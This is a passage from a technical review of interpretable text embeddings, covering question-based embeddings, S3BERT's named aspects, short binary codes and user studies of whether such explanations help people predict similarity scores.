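Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, try to shorten the list of questions. They divide the same 6.8 million texts into 40 clusters, split each cluster into five, and repeat the split twice more. They write and filter questions for the clusters at each level much as Sun and colleagues do, which gives four sets, from 213 general questions to 13,914 specific ones.

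The table compares these sets with two ordinary embeddings and with BM25, a formula from the 1990s that ranks documents by the words they share with a query. The similarity column gives the average rank correlation with human ratings across seven collections of sentence pairs. The search column measures how well each method places relevant documents among its first ten results, where 1 is a perfect score.

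| Method | Similarity | Search |
|---|---|---|
| 213 questions | 0.669 | 0.064 |
| 861 questions | 0.743 | 0.167 |
| 3,462 questions | 0.788 | 0.273 |
| 13,914 questions | 0.793 | 0.316 |
| UAE-Large-V1 | 0.859 | 0.562 |
| OpenAI's Ada | 0.823 | 0.580 |
| BM25 | not tested | 0.432 |

For similarity, 3,462 questions work almost as well as 13,914, and readers have far fewer shared answers to check. Oda and colleagues consider this the best balance. For search, even the largest set does much worse than ordinary embeddings. It also does worse than BM25, which is easier to read because it explains a match with a list of shared words. This is probably because a search often depends on a particular name or term, while the questions are mostly about what kind of text something is. The two ordinary embeddings tested are several years old, so the gap between the question sets and the best current models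 may be larger.

To shorten explanations further, Oda and colleagues link each specific question to a more general one from the level above. They turn both questions into statements and use a language model to estimate whether the specific statement implies the general one. When two texts share answers to several specific questions linked to the same general one, the reader sees only the general question. Accuracy doesn't change, because the program still calculates the score from the specific answers.

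Replacing specific questions with general ones shortens the list but doesn't always make it more accurate. One of the paper's examples compares the search query "what level is blood pressure too low" with a passage that answers it. Both texts get a yes for "Is the information presented in a clinical or educational context?" and "Is the information provided related to health or medical conditions?" The reader instead sees "Does the article discuss physical or anatomical concepts?", but a yes to either original question doesn't imply a yes to this one. A history lesson, for example, has an educational context but needn't mention anatomy. For many pairs of levels, the language model judged that just over two thirds of the specific questions implied their general counterparts, so a sizeable minority may be poor matches.

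General questions tended to match human similarity ratings better than specific ones when Oda and colleagues compared sets of equal size and required high confidence for a yes. Most texts get a no for nearly every specific question, so a small set of specific questions provides little information about a text.

### Whose judgement the answers explain

The shared answers explain exactly how the question-based embedding's score is produced, but not UAE-Large-V1's score for the same texts, even though the networks predict the answers from UAE-Large-V1's vectors. Each network is a probe, so it may find information that has little influence on UAE-Large-V1's similarities. As with pruned embeddings, a good match with human ratings wouldn't show that the two embeddings rank pairs in the same order.

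If a search engine ranks documents by the answers themselves, an explanation that cites those answers describes what the ranking is based on, but it is incomplete. It doesn't show why a text got a "yes" for the question about anatomy, because a network computes that answer from 1,024 unlabelled numbers. The network might have learned that medical texts usually discuss anatomy and answer "yes" for one that doesn't.

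The results also depend on how probable "yes" must be before the program gives that answer. Oda and colleagues got the best accuracy with a threshold of around 0.3, so the program answers "yes" even when the network rates "no" as twice as likely. These doubtful answers seem to contain useful information about similarity, but a reader will take each one as a statement about the text. Oda and colleagues acknowledge that a low threshold may produce a "yes" where a person would say "no".

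### Splitting a sentence vector into aspects

Another approach names groups of coordinates rather than single ones. In *SBERT studies Meaning Representations*, Opitz and Frank (2022) build S3BERT from SBERT, a widely used sentence embedding model. The version they use gives each sentence 384 coordinates. They assign 16 of these to each of 15 aspects of meaning, including negation, number and focus, and leave the other 144 unnamed.

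To train the model, Opitz and Frank converted 1.5 million pairs of sentences into graphs that record aspects of meaning, such as who did what to whom and whether a statement is negated. They used a separate formula for each aspect to measure how similar the two graphs in a pair were. They then adjusted SBERT's last two layers so that, for example, the cosine between the numbers assigned to negation in two sentences' embeddings came close to the negation formula's result. A second training goal kept the overall similarity close to SBERT's original score.

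The overall cosine is a weighted sum of the cosines for the parts. If Fₖ and Gₖ are the two sentences' numbers for aspect k, and e and g are their whole vectors, the weight of the aspect is

|Fₖ| |Gₖ| / (|e| |g|)

Opitz and colleagues give the example of "Two men are singing" and "Three men are singing", whose overall similarity is 0.76. The shared concepts raise the score and the difference in number lowers it. The breakdown below is invented to show how such a total could arise.

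| Part | Cosine | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| concepts | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.57 |
| number | −0.20 | 0.1 | −0.02 |
| everything else | 0.70 | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| Total | | | 0.76 |

If both sentences had contained "two", the cosine for number would have been 1 and the total 0.88. The 16 dimensions within an aspect have no individual meaning, but this doesn't affect the explanation, because rotating them among themselves leaves the aspect's contribution unchanged.

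S3BERT is as accurate as SBERT, the model it came from. Its correlation with human ratings on a standard set of sentence pairs was 0.837, compared with 0.831 for SBERT. When Opitz and Frank trained it without the second goal, the correlation fell to 0.517.

The labels on the parts of the embedding are less reliable. On new sentence pairs, the similarities for number correlated at 0.75 with the formula they were meant to reproduce, those for focus at 0.43 and those for negation at 0.33. The test was harder because it used only pairs of similar sentences. The whole SBERT vector did much worse on all three aspects, but a correlation of 0.33 still means the part labelled "negation" often reflects something else.

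The unnamed part is a bigger problem, because its 144 numbers alone ranked the sentence pairs almost exactly as the whole vector did, with a correlation of 0.993. Among the named aspects, the correlation was 0.88 for concepts and about 0.6 for both number and negation. Deleting all 15 named aspects would barely change the ranking, so the names can't be essential to explaining it.

An aspect can also explain the human rating rather than the model's score. S3BERT gives "two cats are looking at a window" and "a white cat looking out of a window" a similarity of about 0.7, while people gave them 0.52. The cosine for the number aspect is −0.15, and Opitz and Frank suggest this may be why the human rating is lower. That may well be right, but it doesn't explain why the model's score stayed high.

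### Short binary codes

Researchers can also reduce the number of coordinates first and name them afterwards. Iacus and Qi's (2026) method, ISBC, compresses an ordinary embedding into 8 to 32 on/off bits. One network produces the bits and another is trained to rebuild the original embedding from them. Training penalties push the first network to switch on about the same number of bits for each text, and to switch on each bit for about the same share of texts. Researchers then read the documents that switch a bit on to work out what it means.

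A reader has only 16 bits to check. In a collection of 127,600 news stories, the average story had six bits on. But each bit was on for between 34% and 40% of the stories, so an accurate name for any one bit would have to cover more than a third of the collection. Combinations of bits are more specific. The stories had 12,174 different combinations, and the most common one covered only 1% of the stories.

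The bits share some problems with other learned axes. Iacus and Qi found that the combinations of bits depend partly on the random starting values, and don't regard these combinations as the only correct way to sort the documents. Across several collections, the codes also matched existing labels for topics, events and named entities better than labels for emotions or opinions. They may therefore be more useful for showing that two stories are both about an election than for showing that one is more hostile than the other. Iacus and Qi intended the codes for exploring groups of documents, not for replacing similarity scores.

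### What happens when people use the explanations

Sun et al. and Oda et al. both measure how easy an explanation is to use by counting the shared yes answers. This count measures the effort of reading an explanation, but not whether readers understand the model better afterwards. For example, one of Oda et al.'s general questions, "Is the article concerned with enhancing understanding or skills?", is quick to read, but the answer is yes for a vast number of articles. Neither study asked people to predict a similarity score from the answers, and Oda et al. say that a more comprehensive human evaluation is needed.

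Few studies have tested whether explanations help people predict similarity judgements. In one, *Interpretable Semantic Textual Similarity* (2016), four native English speakers scored the similarity of pairs of headlines from 0 to 5. Each saw 12 pairs without an explanation, then 24 with explanatory notes, for example that "Afghan legislators" and "Afghan president" are closely related but don't mean the same. A program produced half of the notes entirely automatically, and the other half used human annotations. Their scores correlated with the reference ratings at 0.83 without notes, 0.92 with the automatic notes and 0.90 with those based on annotations.

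The reference ratings came from people, so the study doesn't show that anyone could predict a model's scores. The difference between 0.83 and 0.92 was not significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.057). Participants always worked without notes first, so they may have improved with practice. The program that wrote the notes had access to a similarity score for each pair, and the published example begins "They are very similar", which comes close to giving the participant the answer.

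In a second experiment in the same paper, four other people rated how far they agreed with a teacher's grades for students' headlines. Average agreement was 7.4 out of 10 without notes, 7.6 with automatic notes and 8.8 with notes based on human annotations. Only the last was a statistically significant improvement. The grades came from the human ratings, so the experiment couldn't show whether the notes would help people reject a bad grade.

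In *Analogies and Feature Attributions for Model Agnostic Explanation of Similarity Learners*, Natesan Ramamurthy, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2022) asked 41 people to predict whether an opaque embedding model rated each of ten pairs of sentences as similar, somewhat similar or dissimilar. Most of the participants had backgrounds in data science, engineering or business analytics. For each pair, they saw three of five kinds of explanation, one at a time. Some explanations listed important words, while others gave analogies, which were other pairs of sentences with the model's scores for them.

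People did significantly better with two of the five kinds: analogies chosen by the researchers' new method, and important words chosen by a formula that accounts for how words interact. But there was no condition without explanations, so the experiment can't show how much either kind helped. Both kinds came close to revealing the answer. The method selects analogies partly because the model gives them nearly the same score as the pair in question. The word-based explanations included the formula's estimate of the score, which in separate tests differed from the model's by only 0.001 on average. Participants didn't know how accurate the estimate was, so they still had to decide whether to trust it, but they could do that without working out the score from the words.

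Results are less encouraging when people have to predict new cases. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants could change example texts and see how a model's predictions and explanations changed. They then tried to predict its output for new texts. They did only slightly better than chance, and those who had seen explanations did no better than those who hadn't. This was true even of linear models that add up a weight for each word, which researchers usually consider readable. The models didn't judge similarity, but the result suggests that people can't always use an explanation just because each part of it has a clear name.

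The most favourable evidence is still Park and colleagues' test of sparse autoencoder features, in which people could usually predict a search model's rankings from the features' names.

There is also little evidence on whether readable explanations help people correct embeddings. *KeySI* (2026) describes an experiment in which eight people adjusted text embeddings either with keywords or by dragging documents closer together on a map. The experiment compared the effort the two methods require, so it can't show whether people need to understand an embedding to improve it.

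In a direct and fairly simple test of question-based embeddings, participants would read three texts and predict which of the last two the model scores as closer to the first. Some would see the shared answers, some would see answers from an unrelated set of texts, and some would see none. The researchers would have to hide the total number of shared answers, since the score can largely be guessed from it. They would also need plenty of cases where the model's judgements differ from people's, so that participants couldn't do well by relying on their own sense of similarity.

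### Replacing an opaque model or explaining it

Opitz and colleagues contrast models that are readable by design with methods that explain an existing model afterwards, such as attributing its scores to pairs of words. A readable model needs its own training and its own list of questions or aspects, which may not suit other kinds of text. Explaining an existing model doesn't reduce its accuracy, but the explanation may misrepresent how the model works. Opitz and colleagues conclude that no method is guaranteed to be faithful and recommend treating the methods as separate pieces of evidence. For example, results from several methods suggest that similarity models give too little weight to negation.

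The best argument for replacing the original model with a readable one is that the explanation describes the calculation that produced the score. This holds only if people use the readable model's scores.

How much accuracy readable embeddings lose depends on the task. For sentence similarity, replacing UAE-Large-V1 with the largest set of questions lowers the correlation with human ratings from 0.859 to 0.793. Someone who has to justify individual decisions might accept that loss. For search, the loss is so large that BM25 would be better. S3BERT loses no accuracy, but 144 of its numbers are unnamed, and they can reproduce almost the entire ranking without the named ones.

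Replacing an ordinary embedding with a readable one is most promising when people know in advance which few properties should matter. A doctor comparing patients' notes may need the answers to only twenty questions, and can check each answer against the notes. Two sets of notes would then count as similar if their answers were similar, and the questions wouldn't have to cover everything else a text could be about.
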